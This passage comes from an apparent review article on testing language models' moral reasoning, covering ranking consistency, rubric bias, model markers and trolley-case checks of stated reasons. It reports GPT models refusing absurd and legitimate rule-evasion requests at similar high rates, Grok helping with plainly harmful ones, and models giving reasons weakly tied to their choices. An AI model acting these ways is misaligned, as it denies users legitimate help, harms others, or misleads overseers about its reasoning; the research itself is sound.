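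Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity between January and April 2026. The models read one-sentence descriptions of two acts and had to say which was worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. A set of 21 questions compared every pair of principles. The six sets ranged from the most severe violations to the mildest, and the researchers presented each in two orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all.

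The researchers read off the probability that a model would choose each option, so they didn't need to repeat each question. They then applied three standards.

| Standard | Sets of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits, and the model follows it at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits, and the model follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
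| The answers could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last standard matters for pluralism because switching between rankings is one way for a model to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Haas and her colleagues think a model with many users should do this. Few of the answers fitted a pattern of switching between rankings.

The choices were far from random. If a model had flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs, its answers would have formed a ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7! ÷ 2²¹). GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the loosest standard in 10 of its 12 sets. But the order of the two options had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one. This figure exaggerates the instability, because it counts even a swap of two neighbouring principles. Some changes were drastic, though. In one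 set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation when the options were in one order and as the second least serious when they were reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But these rankings didn't match the ones in the individual sets. Scores from a trolley benchmark that averages thousands of answers could likewise describe priorities the model rarely applies.

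The researchers had to turn off the models' extended reasoning to read the probabilities, and had to leave out Claude because its developer doesn't release these probabilities. The results therefore don't show how consistent a leading model is with extended reasoning on.

Lazar describes another test of coherence, for which his group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven increasingly desirable versions of a statement, and had models choose between these and other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version over an alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. The best models did so between 70% and 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without chatbot training. Lazar considers coherence the main unsolved problem in AI moral reasoning, since an incoherent model's answers in familiar cases are a poor guide to what it will do in new ones.

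### Better than the median person?

Lazar nevertheless thinks current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He invites sceptics to give any moral problem to one of the best models, with reasoning turned on, and predicts that its answer will almost always be more sensible than most people's. He also points out that models decide which requests to help with and which to deflect for millions of users, which takes some skill in applying norms. His group's results on irrelevant details and rubrics also support this view.

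Other researchers found signs of this earlier. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated a language model's moral evaluations higher in quality than people's, although they could tell which were which. The gap was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. May also says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

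The best models therefore plausibly now write better moral analyses than most people would. But the median person is a low standard, especially when filling in a survey with little reason to try hard. Much of the recent evidence on both sides comes from one group, since Lazar co-wrote the survey, the experiments with lay people and philosophers, and the reanalysis of the rubrics.

Writing a good analysis is also different from acting on one. Lazar distinguishes being able to understand reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied understanding. Models did worse when the group tested whether they would help people get around absurd or unjust rules. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. Grok rarely refused, even when the request was plainly harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better.

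May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and Lazar disagree less than it seems, because a model could produce better moral reasoning than most people, as Lazar believes, without its answers depending on the relevant considerations in the way May requires.

### Whose values, and who does the marking?

Every rubric reflects its writers' view of what matters. Of the experts who wrote Chiu and colleagues' rubrics, 74% were men and 72% came from the United States or Britain. Their rubrics also count illegal advice as a fault. Lazar's group thinks it can be right to help someone evade an unjust rule, so a model that did this might lose marks on Chiu's test and gain them on Lazar's.

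*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas built around 158 values. In one, a pesticide dealer faces ruin if he stops selling products that are poisoning the local water. Models answer in their own words, and two other models match each answer to one or more of four possible actions and check which reasons it covers. The score also weights the actions differently, so it partly rewards a model for reaching the verdict the researchers favour.

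Anyone who writes a rubric relies on some moral views, but critics can dispute a published rubric one criterion at a time, which they can't do with an answer key that contains only verdicts. Testers can also write rival rubrics. Chiu and colleagues made a separate set of 150 dilemmas with rubrics based on five moral theories. Models scored about 65% on the Kantian and utilitarian rubrics, but 57% on those for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

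Using models as markers raises a different problem, because they make mistakes. Chiu and colleagues chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because it could do the marking for $1.91, compared with $156 for GPT-5. It scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with expert markers, one point below GPT-5, which still leaves many mistakes. It didn't obviously favour itself in Zhu and Lazar's study, where it gave its own answers 70.2, close to the average of 70.9 for the other models.

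A bias that all the models share would be harder to detect. Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Another model helped decide which points were unique. The largest group of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. If chatbot training teaches models to value balance, a model will tend to reward it when marking, whether or not a philosopher would. Human markers have weaknesses too, since an answer's length and style can sway them. Testers could combine model and human marking by having experts re-mark a sample of the answers.

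The hardest objection to answer is that models can imitate good explanations as well as good verdicts. None of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict. The MoralLens study found that the reasons models gave after choosing were often only weakly related to their choices. A tester has to find out whether the model treats the same reason as important in the next case, because asking for a longer explanation or marking it more strictly won't solve this problem.

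### A use for trolley cases

Trolley cases suit this check because philosophers have invented dozens of them to separate one reason from another. Suppose a model refuses to push the large man because it would be wrong to use him as a means. The tester can then present Thomson's loop, where turning the trolley saves the five only if the trolley hits the workman. If that was its actual reason, the model should refuse again or explain why the loop is different. If the model's stated reason is instead the physical force of the push, the tester can replace the push with a trap door.

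The tester needs to know what the model's explanation implies about the next case, but not which verdicts are right. The model should also be free to withdraw its principle, as Thomson withdrew hers when she found a case it didn't fit. The tester would have to move the cases to a new setting, such as a flooded mine or a chemical plant, to prevent the model from reciting a familiar discussion.

A tester could also write a long version of a case to find out whether the model notices what matters and asks for missing information. The model might receive several pages of messages from a rail yard, most of them irrelevant, with no list of options and a chance to ask questions. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent who overlooks a feature at the start is at a disadvantage in every later step, which makes it hard to assess each ability separately. Comparing results from the long and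 short versions would help. If a model goes wrong in the long version but reasons well in the short one, it can probably weigh the lives at stake but failed to notice the danger to them.
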